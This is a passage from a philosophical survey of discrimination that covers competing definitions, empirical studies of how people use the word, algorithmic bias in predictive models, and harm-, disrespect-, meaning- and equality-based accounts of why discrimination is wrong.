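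The social salience requirement explains why nepotism is different, but it has its own counterexamples. On this view, a manager who hates people with green eyes and fires all of them does not discriminate, because eye colour matters in very few other settings. Yet he does the same thing, from the same kind of dislike, as a manager who hates women and fires all of them. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson is among those who have challenged the requirement. Someone who accepts it can say that the green-eyed employees have suffered a serious wrong of another kind, but it is not obvious why that wrong needs a different word.

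On the *group disadvantage* view, the trait must belong to a group that is badly off, or that people have often discriminated against in the past. This fits the cases people care about most, but it has the same difficulty with green eyes and can also include too much. People with low intelligence tend to be poorer, but few would say that a university discriminates when it selects the most able applicants.

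### Whether a minority can discriminate against a majority

The group disadvantage view is the only one of the four that is *asymmetrical*. The other three depend on the kind of trait involved. If sex is socially salient or immutable, it is so for both men and women, so either can be victims of discrimination. The group disadvantage view depends instead on which groups are badly off, and these might include women but not men. In that case, a woman who refuses to hire men would not be discriminating against them, even if she is treating them unfairly.

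Philosophers on both sides say they are describing what people ordinarily mean by "discrimination". Sommer Degn tested this with 1,487 Americans, a sample representative of the country by sex, age and race. Each participant read one story and said how far they agreed that it described something discriminatory. The stories concerned hiring, dating, exclusion from a club, and parents who joked and complained about parents of the other sex. Each story had two versions, one in which a member of a majority treated a member of a minority badly and one in which the roles were reversed.

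More than half of the respondents saw discrimination in every version of every story. This included the story about joking parents, although one philosopher had argued that mothers who joke about fathers' incompetence with babies do not discriminate, because women cannot discriminate against men. Respondents mostly named the familiar minorities as the groups that suffer discrimination most often. They seem to think that anyone can be a victim, but that some people are victims much more often.

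The Danish study looked at whether people can discriminate against their own group. Respondents were more likely to see discrimination when the employer and the applicant had different ethnic backgrounds. Whether the two were of the same sex made no such difference, so a woman can apparently discriminate against women.

This is fairly good evidence about how Americans use the word. However, the employer in the hiring stories showed some dislike of men or women as employees, which may have made the stories unusually clear cases. The survey also did not cover disability, where people might answer differently. More importantly, the majority may be using a poor concept. Sommer Degn thinks a definition that matches ordinary usage has "squatter's rights", meaning we should keep it until someone shows it is defective. Defenders of the group disadvantage view can still try to show this, but they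 can't say that everybody already agrees with them. They also don't need an asymmetrical definition to hold that discrimination against disadvantaged groups is usually worse.

### Lone individuals and groups without a name

Under the everyday definition, a victim can be an individual or a group. An individual can be a victim because of a trait that many others share. If a company has only ever had one female applicant and rejected her for being a woman, it discriminated against her on all four views.

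The case is less clear when nobody else has the trait. Suppose a manager refuses to promote Tom because Tom once beat him at chess. On the unrestricted view this is discrimination, but on the social salience and group disadvantage views it is only a grudge. Thomsen (2017) describes discrimination as disadvantageous treatment of one *group* compared with another, because of what distinguishes them, and leaves open whether only certain groups count. We could call Tom a group of one, but then every personal quarrel at work could count as discrimination.

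Predictive models make it harder to tell whether a person is being treated as an individual or as a member of a group. A model with 20 yes-or-no features can distinguish 2²⁰ kinds of people, or just over a million. If a company has 10,000 applicants, many may have a combination of features that no other applicant has. The model's predictions about them are still based on a pattern in other people's data, which people may not have noticed or named.

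*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes how some Dutch companies charged more for car insurance if a customer's apartment number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. Presumably the companies had found that people at such addresses had more accidents. Nobody else thinks of these people as a group, and they probably don't either.

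The same authors also imagine an electricity company that looks at customers who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. Over five years, 5% of them disappeared without paying their bills, which averaged €1,000. The company now asks everyone in this group for a €1,000 deposit, but asks their neighbours for only €100. If most people in the group had dark skin, the three features together would be a proxy for skin colour. But suppose the group has the same share of women and of each ethnicity as the whole country.

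Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius say the deposit could still be unfair. The people in the group might already be poor, and the car they drive seems to have little to do with paying for electricity. Alice, who is in the group, has never missed a payment but has to pay the deposit because of what other people did. But Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius mostly call this "differentiation" and reserve "discrimination" for protected traits such as ethnicity. The generic definition, which doesn't restrict the traits, would count the deposit as discrimination and leave open whether it is wrong.

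In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Wachter describes two kinds of group that a model can use but that don't match a protected trait. Some are easy to understand, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others come from data such as mouse movements or the pixels in a picture, and a human may be unable to say what their members have in common. Wachter finds that both kinds usually fail the tests lawyers use to decide who deserves protection, including immutability, past oppression and social salience. The Oxford Internet Institute notes, for example, that "people who scroll slowly" are not a socially salient group.

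Wachter still thinks that the law should protect them, since they can lose access to jobs, loans and other important goods just as members of familiar groups can. Wachter also considers such traits immutable in practice. Someone who scrolls slowly could learn to scroll faster, but has no reason to if they don't know that a bank counts slow scrolling against them.

The social salience view may also cover some unnamed groups. One company's rule about apartment numbers only makes car insurance more expensive. But if banks, landlords and employers all used the same score, and it marked down people who scroll slowly, those people would do worse in many areas of life, as members of a socially salient group can, although no one would know that they were a group. They should count under this view if salience matters because disadvantages in many areas of life add up, but not if it matters because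 people recognise each other as members of a group and treat each other accordingly.

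## Whether unfairness is part of the definition, and what makes favouring unfair

A bank that marks people down for scrolling slowly discriminates under the generic definition even if it does nothing wrong, but under the everyday definition it does so only if the favouring is unfair. Philosophers have defended both definitions, and Lippert-Rasmussen has defended one in between.

### Wrong by definition, neutral, or a warning sign

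Suppose a director is making a film about black people living in Harlem and considers only black actors for the main parts. Lippert-Rasmussen mentions a case like this because many people do not think it is unjust, even though the director treats applicants differently by race.

A *moralised* definition counts an act as discrimination only if it is wrong, so if the director does nothing wrong, he does not discriminate. The United Nations uses such a definition, which begins with "any unfair treatment or arbitrary distinction" based on race, sex and other traits. One argument for this kind of definition is that people don't call a distinction discrimination when they think it is justified. The philosopher Lawrence Blum, in *Racial Discrimination and Color Blindness*, points out that nobody accuses a college of discriminating against applicants with a D average, or a state university of discriminating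 against non-residents when it favours residents. If "discrimination" only meant unequal treatment, both would clearly count.

The drawback is that people who disagree about the ethics of a policy can't agree on what to call it. Hellman (2014), reviewing Lippert-Rasmussen's book *Born Free and Equal?*, notes that defenders of affirmative action sometimes call it permissible discrimination and sometimes deny that it is discrimination. They may hold the same view of the policy in either case.

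On a *neutral* definition, the director discriminates and is entitled to. Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, describes discrimination as a form of differential treatment, only some of which is intrinsically wrong. He argues that people who mix the question of what discrimination is with the question of whether it is wrong tend to build moral views into the definition without examining them. For example, someone might restrict discrimination to immutable traits because rejecting students with poor grades seems acceptable. That restriction rests on the moral claim that we may hold people's choices against them, which needs an argument.

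It is harder to leave unfairness out of the definition of indirect discrimination, in which a rule that doesn't mention a trait falls more heavily on the people who have it. Almost any rule falls more heavily on some group. In *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges*, Thomsen considers four ways to refine the concept and finds that only adding a condition of moral wrongness is both plausible and helpful. But he thinks this condition creates new problems that may outweigh its benefits.

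Lippert-Rasmussen's intermediate definition, which Sangiuliano sets out, adds to the generic one that the act must belong to a widespread pattern of similar acts, and that this must make it harmful or disrespectful. Meeting these conditions is "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness", but it does not make an act wrong by definition. This fits the way accusations of discrimination put the accused on the defensive, even though the accused may still have a good defence.

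Hellman doubts that this position is stable. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, an employer who rejects an applicant for having freckles does not discriminate, because freckles are not socially salient. Lippert-Rasmussen says the definition does not depend on a theory of what makes discrimination wrong, but Hellman finds it hard to see what else could justify excluding freckles. She suggests that discrimination may be what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin calls an "interpretive concept". People who use such a concept share many examples but disagree about the values behind them. If so, we would have to start from clear cases, such as racial segregation, work out what made them wrong, and use the answer to decide which doubtful cases are discrimination. Hellman acknowledges that this is controversial.

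The neutral definition has a practical advantage for predictive models. Anyone who can see that a hiring model's formula subtracts half a point from women's scores can call this discrimination without first deciding whether it is wrong. Under Hellman's procedure, or a moralised definition, they would have to decide that first.

### What speakers convey when they say "discriminatory"

The neutral definition may depart from ordinary usage. Willemsen, Sommer Degn and colleagues (2024), in *"Wrongful discrimination" – a tautological claim?*, tested this in two ways, first by looking at large collections of texts. In news articles since 2010, writers mostly pair "discriminatory" with negative adjectives, in phrases like "unjust and discriminatory". On a scale from −1 (strongly negative) to +1 (strongly positive), the 20 adjectives most often paired with it averaged −0.51. Those paired with "selective",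 which has a similar descriptive meaning, averaged +0.11.

In the early nineteenth century, by contrast, American writers praised "nice" or "careful" discrimination. In 1846 a reviewer complimented a Dr Palfrey on describing a preacher's qualities with "nice discrimination". From the 1860s "unjust discrimination" and "unfair discrimination" became common. By the 1930s these phrases were in decline, and "racial discrimination" replaced them. Willemsen and colleagues infer that writers stopped adding "unjust" because the word "discrimination" had come to express disapproval by itself. This is plausible, but a change of subject could explain part of the pattern, since "unjust discrimination" was also a legal phrase in disputes about American railway charges and appears in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887.

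The researchers then ran two experiments on whether a speaker can call something discriminatory and then deny that it is wrong without contradiction. Participants read sentences such as "The corporation's policy is discriminatory but it is not morally wrong" and rated whether each was a contradiction, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). In the second experiment, with 1,256 participants, such sentences averaged 6.0 with "discriminatory" and 2.5 with "selective". The first experiment gave a similar result for policies. But when the sentence described someone's behaviour as discriminatory and not morally wrong, the average was 5.05, almost at the midpoint of the scale.

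Willemsen and colleagues conclude that "discrimination is wrongful" is a tautology, but their results seem too weak to support that. An average of 6 is only one point above the midpoint, and the ratings varied widely, so many participants must have seen little or no contradiction. The results do show that most speakers convey disapproval when they call something discriminatory, and that anyone who uses the word neutrally should say so.

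When participants in the second experiment read that something was "unfair", "disrespectful" or "offensive" but not morally wrong, the average rating across the three words was only 3.8. These words were apparently easier to separate from moral wrongness than "discriminatory" was. The average may not hold for "unfair" alone, but it suggests that people who call something discriminatory often mean more than that it is unfair.

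### Bias defined as unfair discrimination

Computer scientists take a moralised definition of *bias* from Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*, which counts a system as biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. A system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". In their example, a program that advises a lender is not biased if it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, but it is biased if it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames.

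An error is bias in this sense only if it is systematic and someone loses by it. A program that wrongly rejects one applicant because of a random fault is not biased, since the error isn't systematic. A statistically biased estimate of employees' average performance is systematically wrong, but it is not biased in this sense if nobody loses anything by it.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Friedman and Nissenbaum also distinguished three origins of bias. *Preexisting* bias comes from social institutions and practices, *technical* bias from technical constraints, and *emergent* bias from the way people use a system.

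The definition explains bias as systematic, unfair discrimination, so we can't use bias to explain why a system discriminates unfairly. Saying that a lending program is unfair because it is biased would mean only that it is unfair because it systematically and unfairly discriminates. The definition therefore depends on its test for unfair grounds, which is whether they are "unreasonable or inappropriate". A ground can be unreasonable because it does not help the lender achieve its aim, or inappropriate even though it does help.

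### The relevance test

The example of the ethnic surnames suggests that grounds are unfair when they are irrelevant to the decision. Applied to a job, the argument goes like this:

1. A choice between people has a purpose. A company hires people to get its work done well.
2. A feature of a person is relevant if it bears on how well choosing that person would serve the purpose.
3. Favouring someone because of an irrelevant feature is unfair to others who would have served the purpose at least as well.
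4. An applicant's sex has no bearing on how well they would do this job.
5. So an employer who favours men because they are men is unfair to equally qualified women.

Lindloff and Siegert hold that distinguishing between people by *relevant* characteristics is fair, and that fairness sometimes requires it. They imagine a model that designs one school curriculum from data on every child in the world. No group is missing from the data or over-represented, but the curriculum requires a disabled boy, a girl who rarely speaks and everyone else to learn the same things at the same speed. Lindloff and Siegert regard this as discrimination, although the model treats all the children alike.

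The test suits models because it does not depend on anyone's motive. Blum says that someone who selects people by an irrelevant feature is unjust to the person excluded, whether they hold a grudge or honestly think the feature is relevant.

What is relevant depends on the purpose, though, so race can sometimes be relevant. Blum imagines a school club that teaches students to communicate and work with members of other racial groups. Few white students apply, and some of them are only moderately interested. If the organiser admits these less interested students ahead of keener Latino students so that the club has enough members of each group, race is relevant, because the club could not serve its purpose otherwise. The film director may consider race for the same reason.

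"Relevant" is also ambiguous for a model. If its labels come from past reviews in which managers underrated women, an applicant's sex is relevant to predicting the label but not to the company's purpose in hiring.

#### An employer who tosses a coin

Choosing between people on an irrelevant basis is not enough for discrimination. An employer who tosses a coin to choose between two applicants uses something irrelevant to the job. If the applicants are equally good, this seems perfectly fair, and premise 3 does not obviously explain why. If one is clearly better and loses the toss, she can complain that the method was unfair to her, but it would be odd for her to say the employer discriminated against her.

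A defender can limit the test to features of the applicants themselves, which excludes the coin. Blum's example of two employers shows that a difficulty remains. Yvonne hires only people with a particular golden skin tone, which some members of every racial group have. Amy refuses to hire black people. Both reject Terry, a well-qualified black applicant. Skin tone and race are equally irrelevant to the work, but most people would think Amy's rejection worse. Blum concludes that reliance on irrelevant features cannot be the central wrong in racial discrimination. Amy's decision, unlike Yvonne's, also expresses a widespread prejudice.

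#### A restaurant with racist customers

Suppose two waiters are equally good at serving, but a restaurant would take £10,000 a week if it hired the white one and £9,000 if it hired the black one, because some customers would avoid a restaurant with a black waiter. If the owner's purpose is profit, race is relevant to that purpose. An owner who hires the white waiter for this reason still seems to discriminate against the black one, even if he has no prejudice himself. A model that predicted takings accurately would recommend the same choice.

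Restaurants exist to make money, so the defender can't easily show that race is irrelevant by replying that a restaurant's real purpose is to serve food well. Owners may normally consider what customers like, and can prefer a friendly waiter to a rude one for that reason. Philosophers call features that matter because of how others respond to them *reaction qualifications*. *When (if ever) is discrimination based on reaction qualifications permissible?*, by Andersen, Midtgaard and Pedersen, discusses an answer from luck egalitarianism, roughly the view that people should not be worse off than others through bad luck. On this answer, one of the two things that matter is whether candidates can affect the qualification by their own choices, as a rude waiter can by learning to be polite. A black waiter cannot do anything about the customers' racism.

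This difference is real, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the white actors whom the film director turns away can't change their race either. The restaurant seems to differ in that race matters there only because of the customers' prejudice, which should not count against anyone. That may well be right, but it is a moral judgement about which relevant features an employer may use, and the relevance test was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

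Many people nevertheless seem to reason as the test recommends. Aarhus University's *When Do People View Discrimination as Morally Acceptable?* summarises Ida Bruun Nørregaard's article on when Danes and Americans accept discrimination in recruitment. It reports that their acceptance depends on how accurate the statistical differences between groups are. This helps explain the test's appeal, but it is not evidence that the test is correct, since accurate figures about the restaurant's takings would not make its owner's choice fair.

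#### A purpose that is itself unjust

American officials once used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting. Literacy was relevant to that purpose because the states had given black citizens worse schools. So the tests meet the standard if we judge relevance by the officials' own purpose. The defender has to add that the purpose must be *legitimate*.

With both repairs, favouring is unfair when it rests on a feature that is irrelevant to a legitimate purpose, or relevant only for a reason that should not count. This test handles all three cases and matches Friedman and Nissenbaum's two words fairly well. Irrelevant grounds are "unreasonable", while prejudiced customers and unjust purposes make grounds "inappropriate". But relevance alone no longer explains unfairness, because to apply the test we must already know which purposes are legitimate and which reasons count. Philosophers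 appeal to harm, disrespect or inequality to settle that.

### Imposing a contested view of fairness

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025) objects that most current accounts of algorithmic bias rely on contested views of justice. In laws, official guidelines and activism, calling an algorithm biased amounts to demanding that someone repair it, compensate people or restrict its use. The paper argues that when we exercise power over others, we may make a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it, because otherwise we are bullying them. Common accounts of bias assume that inequality is unjust in itself and that anything which adds to an injustice is wrong. The paper argues that people can reasonably reject both assumptions, so it is wrong to impose these accounts on others.

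Two people disagree reasonably, in the sense used here, only if their disagreement is rational and would survive flawless reasoning, their evidence is equally good, and both have adequate moral motives. Someone who rejects evolution because they overlooked the evidence does not meet this standard.

A medical example illustrates the disagreement about inequality. Human graders detect 90% of serious cases of an eye disease caused by diabetes, whatever the patient's ethnic group. A new algorithm detects 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. For every 1,000 serious cases in that group, the algorithm finds 70 more than the graders did, but 30 fewer than it finds per 1,000 in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would reject the algorithm, and a moderate one would say there is at least something wrong with using it. Someone who thinks justice requires only that everybody has enough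 might see nothing wrong.

The paper uses the example of Taylor Swift to show that adding to an injustice is not always wrong. Her looks and whiteness may have given her unfair advantages, and every ticket she sells makes her richer. Even so, it seems implausible that she acts wrongly by selling tickets.

One objection is that this principle would protect almost any algorithm, because libertarians think a distribution is unjust only if it results from force, theft or fraud, and a lender can reject black applicants without using any of these. The paper argues that libertarianism is a theory of when force is justified, and doesn't imply that an act is morally acceptable just because force may not be used to stop it. A libertarian can oppose a law against private discrimination but still think such discrimination is wrong and support social pressure against it. Those who think it isn't wrong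 would have to show that it involves neither harm nor disrespect, or that neither matters. So we may call an algorithm biased if it rejects a black applicant and accepts a white one with the same risk of default.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* then proposes a definition that people with different views of justice could accept. An algorithm is biased against a group if it is less accurate for that group, if using it is unjust even by the most permissive reasonable standard, and if nobody could reasonably deny that the injustice involves its users failing in their responsibilities. Suppose the eye algorithm found only 89% of cases in the ethnic group. It would do worse than the human graders on these patients, and a doctor who used it to assess them would fall below the normal standard of care. Egalitarians, libertarians and those who think everyone should have enough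 could all object to its use.

This is a good answer for such cases, but it is too narrow as an account of unfair favouring because it requires lower accuracy. The model that predicts the restaurant's takings could be equally accurate for black and white waiters, and using it to hire people would still be discriminatory.

A more general answer is that the objection concerns what we may demand of others, not what is unfair. An algorithm can favour people unfairly even if campaigners are not entitled to impose that judgement on its owner. The principle also has trouble meeting its own standard, because telling regulators and activists to stop calling certain algorithms biased is itself a moral demand, and careful philosophers disagree about whether public demands need this kind of justification.

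In *On the Very Concept of Discrimination*, Godman (2025) argues that public acceptance matters mainly for key concepts such as "discrimination", rather than for moral principles. If so, philosophers who adopt the neutral definition must also justify it to the public, since most people use the word to condemn.

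## What makes discrimination wrong

If a manager fires a woman because he dislikes women, the dismissal can't be wrong only because her sex is irrelevant to her work. To explain what else is wrong, philosophers have looked at what the dismissal does to her, how the manager reasoned, what message it sends and what position women hold in society.

Most theories of what makes discrimination wrong are meant to explain why there is a reason against it, which other reasons may outweigh. Slavny and Parr (2015), in *Harmless Discrimination*, give the example of a man who loses out under an affirmative action policy although he has never benefited from the advantages men have. The policy treats him unfairly, but it may still be right overall if it makes opportunities for men and women fairer.

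### Harm

The harm-based account holds that discrimination is wrong when, and because, it makes people worse off. Lippert-Rasmussen developed it most fully in *Born Free and Equal?*. On his account, people must be worse off than they would be in "some suitable alternative situation" without the discrimination (quoted in Slavny and Parr). Sangiuliano writes that both Lippert-Rasmussen and Richard Arneson also give special weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off and don't deserve to be. This weighting explains why refusing to hire members of a poor minority usually seems worse than refusing to hire members of a rich majority, even if each victim loses the same salary.

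Thousands of refusals to hire can together keep a minority poor, yet a single employer could truthfully say that hiring fairly would have made no noticeable difference. *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?* (Arneson, 2006) describes a related problem, using a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose people don't mind neighbours of another race but don't want to live where their own race is in the minority. As families move in and out, the town becomes sharply segregated. If the white families are richer and better educated, black children lose contacts that would have helped them. Arneson thinks this could justify a law against racial discrimination in housing, although perhaps none of the families did anything wrong.

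Wrongs that cause no harm are a bigger problem for the account. Sangiuliano imagines that the manager fires the woman because he dislikes women, but convinces everyone that her work was poor. She finds a better-paid job, nobody ever learns his real reason, and the dismissal does not affect the position of women in general. He still seems to have wronged her.

Slavny and Parr try to rule out the replies to such cases one at a time. They start with Lippert-Rasmussen's example of the head of a German university in the 1930s who discriminates against a Jewish employee over promotion. The employee has to emigrate to the United States, where he ends up much better off. A defender of the harm-based account can reply that the head had every reason to expect harm, or that he contributed to a persecution that did enormous harm. The defender can also compare the employee's new life with one in which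 he stayed and nobody discriminated against him again.

None of this explains what is wrong with the conduct of Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge who dislikes being around people with dark skin. She rejects dark-skinned applicants, but only after using her connections to get them extra places at Oxford, which they like just as much. The rejections do them no harm, and she would not reject them if it harmed them. She also hides this so well that it encourages nobody else to discriminate.

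A defender can still say that the applicants lost a place at Cambridge and the woman lost her job, even though something else made up for it. These losses are the local disadvantage that the generic definition requires. But if a local disadvantage is enough to make an act wrong, all discrimination is by definition wrong in at least one respect, including the film director's decision to consider only black actors for parts set in Harlem.

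Slavny and Parr also describe a man who votes against appointing someone because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her. She loses nothing. This counterexample is less convincing because, on the generic definition, he hasn't discriminated against her but only shown that he would like to.

Other defenders widen the notion of harm. The philosopher Katharina Berndt Rasmussen suggests that being the object of a hostile attitude is itself a harm, even if it doesn't affect someone's wellbeing. Slavny and Parr object that this answers rival views "simply by colonising them", since any objectionable attitude would then count as a harm. Shu Ishida says instead that the manager frustrates the woman's reasonable preference not to suffer discrimination. Sangiuliano replies that we then need to know why the preference is reasonable. If it is reasonable because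 discrimination harms people, the argument is circular, and if it is reasonable for another reason, that reason explains the wrong.

Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that a truly harmless dismissal is not wrong, and that the manager only shows a bad character. Arneson has suggested a rule-based version of the account. People who follow a rule against all discrimination will probably do less harm than people who decide case by case whether their discrimination is harmless, so the manager acts wrongly by breaking a good rule. This version gives everyone a reason to condemn him, but it explains less well why the woman in particular has a complaint, since the rule exists to protect other people from other managers.

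*Is Discrimination Harmful?* raises a further problem for the harm-based account, using the case of someone who kills a person because of their race. The killing is obviously wrong, but if death is the end of a person, nobody is left to be worse off afterwards. The account can then identify a harm only by making a controversial metaphysical assumption. Most people would accept that death harms someone by taking away the years they would have had, so this problem seems less serious than Helen's case.

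### Disrespect

The wrong in Helen's case seems to lie in her attitude to the applicants. In 1992 the legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued that it is wrong to judge someone incorrectly "to be of lesser moral worth" and to treat them accordingly, however small the effects. He has since given up this view.

Lippert-Rasmussen objected to Alexander's view with an example of two scientists who perform equally painful experiments on animals for a small benefit to humans. The example assumes that animals have the same moral status as humans. One scientist believes, with good reason, that animals have a lower status. The other knows that they are equal and experiments on them anyway. Only the first acts on a false belief about the animals' status, so only the first shows disrespect in Alexander's sense. But if either scientist acts worse, it is surely the second.

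Eidelson's account avoids this result. He holds that respecting people as equals means giving their interests equal weight unless there is a good reason not to. Both scientists fail to do this for the animals, and the one who knows better also shows *contempt*, a more serious form of disrespect. The manager fails in the same way when he treats the woman's sex as a reason to care less about her interests, whether or not he believes that women have a lower moral status.

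Lippert-Rasmussen answered with another pair, Red and White, who experiment on people mainly because others do. Both believe, falsely but with good grounds, that one group, the Yorks, has a lower moral status than another, the Lancasters. Red experiments on Yorks, and White on Lancasters. White ignores the higher status that White believes Lancasters have, which is contempt in Eidelson's sense. Red shows no such contempt, but White does not clearly act worse than Red.

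Thomsen (2023), in *No Disrespect*, tries to state the account as precisely as possible before rejecting it. He suggests that someone disrespects a victim when

$$\frac{\text{weight given to the victim's interests}}{\text{weight those interests deserve}} < \frac{\text{weight given to other people's interests}}{\text{weight those interests deserve}}$$

Suppose the interests of men and women both deserve a weight of 10. If an employer gives women's interests a weight of 5 and men's 10, the ratios of weight given to weight deserved are 0.5 for women and 1 for men. If another employer gives women's interests 10 and men's 20, the ratios are 1 and 2. He also disrespects women, although he gives their interests all the weight they deserve. Firefighters who save a baby before a parrot do not disrespect the parrot if its interests really do deserve less weight.

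Thomsen argues that even disrespect of this kind need not make an act worse. Suppose two researchers could each permissibly test a new cure on either human volunteers or rats, and both choose rats. Suppose also that rats have a lower status than humans, but their interests still matter. One researcher gives those interests less weight than they deserve, while the other gives them full weight. The first researcher may deserve some blame, but the first researcher's experiment seems no worse than the second's.

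This fits a general view about motives defended by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A person who saves someone from drowning in the hope of a reward does the right thing for a poor reason. The reason affects what we think of the rescuer, but not whether the rescue was permissible. If the same is true of dismissals, the manager whose sexism harmed nobody is a bad person but did nothing impermissible.

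Scanlon himself makes an exception for discrimination. He thinks it may be permissible to refuse someone a benefit, but not because one regards their race as inferior. Arneson's 2006 essay suggests how this could be so, for people who accept a morality based on individual rights, a framework he would not ultimately endorse. An older brother who refuses to share his ice cream out of spite may be entitled to keep it. We can describe his refusal "thinly", without his motive, and find nothing wrong with it. But we can also judge the refusal and the spite together, and may find the combination wrong.

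Thomsen has a counterexample to the disrespect account too. Adam is forming a study group and gives less weight to Fatima's interests because she is Arab. But he also enjoys the company of Arab people, and the two exactly cancel out, so he invites her. He disrespects her, but there seems to be nothing wrong with the invitation. A defender of the account can reply that Adam hasn't discriminated against Fatima, because he hasn't disadvantaged her, and that the account only has to explain why disrespect makes *discrimination* wrong. If Adam had left her out because he gave her interests less weight, she would have a complaint that she would not have if he had just wanted a smaller group.

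Thomsen varies Helen's case by replacing her prejudice with a drunken bet that she can sort applicants by race without anyone noticing. She takes care that no one is worse off as a result. Thomsen finds this about as bad as the original case and concludes that something other than disrespect must be troubling us, perhaps that she abuses her position. But using applicants to win a bet also seems disrespectful, even if she is careful with their interests. The example therefore counts more against a narrow definition of disrespect than against the general idea that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful.

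### Demeaning social meaning

Hellman also argues that discrimination is wrong because it shows a lack of respect, but holds that the disrespect lies in what an act means rather than in what the person acting was thinking. In *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, Hellman (2014) argues that an act wrongfully discriminates when it "expresses denigration" and the person or institution acting has power over the person affected.

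One of Hellman's examples is Robben Island, where the South African authorities made Nelson Mandela and other black prisoners wear short trousers, while white, Indian and mixed-race prisoners wore long ones. In South Africa at the time, shorts were clothes for boys, so the rule expressed the view that black men ranked with children. Hellman argues that the rule did not humiliate Mandela, who kept his dignity, just as the order to move to the back of a segregated bus did not humiliate Rosa Parks, who refused. Both practices still wronged them, so how the victim feels can't be what makes such practices wrong.

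The meaning of an act depends on history. Firing people for being women repeats what employers have long done to keep women in a lower position. Firing people because their surnames have three syllables would be unfair, but it would not suggest that they are inferior. Hellman holds that demeaning someone also requires power over them, because an employee who insults his employer does not put her in a lower position. Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality* (2020), disagrees. A male student who keeps a woman out of a study group because she is a woman can demean her, although neither has power over the other.

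Sangiuliano tests accounts based on social meaning by imagining a tourist who doesn't know the language well and unknowingly says a slur. If it harms nobody and the tourist's ignorance is innocent, it's hard to see what was wrong with saying it. If it does hurt someone, or the tourist should have known better, then harm or disrespect explains the wrong. The word's meaning doesn't seem to matter by itself in either case.

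Hellman could answer that a tourist has no power over the people who hear the slur. But the same difficulty arises with a manager who has just arrived from abroad and innocently uses the word for his staff. He has power over them, and the word is demeaning, but we would expect the staff to correct him rather than accuse him of wronging them.

One reply is that an act's meaning is the attitude people could reasonably attribute to the person who did it, given the whole situation and not just convention. Once the staff knew the new manager had misunderstood the word, they could not reasonably attribute contempt to him. This reply deals with the slur case, but it makes the account depend much more on what the person was actually thinking.

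Another reply, from the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, is that demeaning acts cause a harm of their own. By holding her sex against her, the manager denies the woman recognition of her identity as something of value. Sangiovanni thinks this explains the harmless dismissal too. There, though, the woman and everyone else believe she lost her job because of her work. She could suffer this harm without knowing if it lies in her relationship with the manager, but not if it has to affect how she is able to see herself.

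### Three ways of failing to treat people as equals

Moreau thinks it is a mistake to look for a single thing that makes discrimination wrong, because people who have experienced it complain of different things. But she thinks all these complaints concern equality. A theory that objects only to the use of irrelevant traits implies that a university wrongs a white applicant and a black applicant in the same way if it rejects each for their race. Moreau objects that such a theory leaves out inequality, which most laws against discrimination explicitly mention. On her account, discrimination wrongs people when it fails to treat them as the equals of others. This can happen in at least three ways, and any one of them is enough to make discrimination wrong.

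The first is *subordination*, which gives one group a lower standing in society than another. Members of the lower-standing group have less power, others take their complaints less seriously, and people associate them with unflattering stereotypes. Ordinary arrangements can also help keep a group in this position by treating another group's needs as normal. Her example is the division of public toilets into men's and women's, which makes people who fit neither category seem abnormal or invisible.

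Discrimination can also take away someone's *deliberative freedom*, the freedom to decide where to live, what work to do or how to dress without having to treat one's race, sex or another trait as a drawback. A gay man who has to consider before each job application whether the employer will mind that he is gay has less of this freedom than other applicants. People have a right to this freedom only when it would not burden others too much.

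The last of the three is denying people a *basic good*, something they need in order to be, and be seen as, full and equal members of society. Beeghly, in *Discrimination and the Value of Lived Experience*, gives clean water as an example. Moreau's book opens with several cases of discrimination, including the lack of safe drinking water on indigenous reserves in Canada, when nearby communities have easy access to it.

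None of the three requires a particular motive. Beeghly describes how Moreau applies the same account to the Canadian military, where sexual jokes are a form of open discrimination. The military's procedure for reporting harassment also discourages victims from coming forward because it does not guarantee confidentiality. No one designed it to disadvantage women, but it does, and Moreau thinks it can wrong them in the same ways as open discrimination.

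Critics doubt that the three wrongs are separate. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, argues that a loss of deliberative freedom is not a distinct ground for objecting to discrimination. Someone has to keep their race in mind in every decision only if people of that race are treated badly almost everywhere, which is much the same as being subordinate. Moreau accepts that we often can't understand how discrimination affects someone without knowing how society treats their group. But she holds that "I can't plan my life freely" is a different complaint from "people like me rank below others". The complaints do seem different, but that doesn't show that losing deliberative freedom would wrong anyone in a society without subordination.

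Smith (2024) argues in *Pluralist Theories of Wrongful Discrimination* that the three wrongs are not all failures to treat some people as the equals of others. For example, a government that supplied no clean water to anyone would wrong everyone without treating anyone as an inferior.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Moreau on Discrimination*, points out that Moreau has not shown that her three wrongs are the only ones. Moreau does not claim that they are. Beeghly would add wrongs that need not involve inequality, such as failing to treat people as individuals. A longer list will fit more cases, but makes it harder to say what they have in common or why we should call them all by one name.

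In *The Powers of Discrimination*, Dorfman and Dagan (2025) give up the search for a common standard and argue that what makes discrimination wrong depends on the social practice and the powers it gives people. An employer has the power to hire for certain purposes, so we have to ask what those purposes are and whether he uses the power in a way that holds people's traits against them. This explains why refusing someone a job differs from refusing someone a date, but it brings back the problem of deciding which purposes are legitimate.

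### The flaw of being biased

Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, think there is a common flaw, but that philosophers have looked for the wrong kind of thing. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each specific moral wrong that philosophers have proposed, such as harm or disrespect, is missing from some cases of wrongful discrimination.
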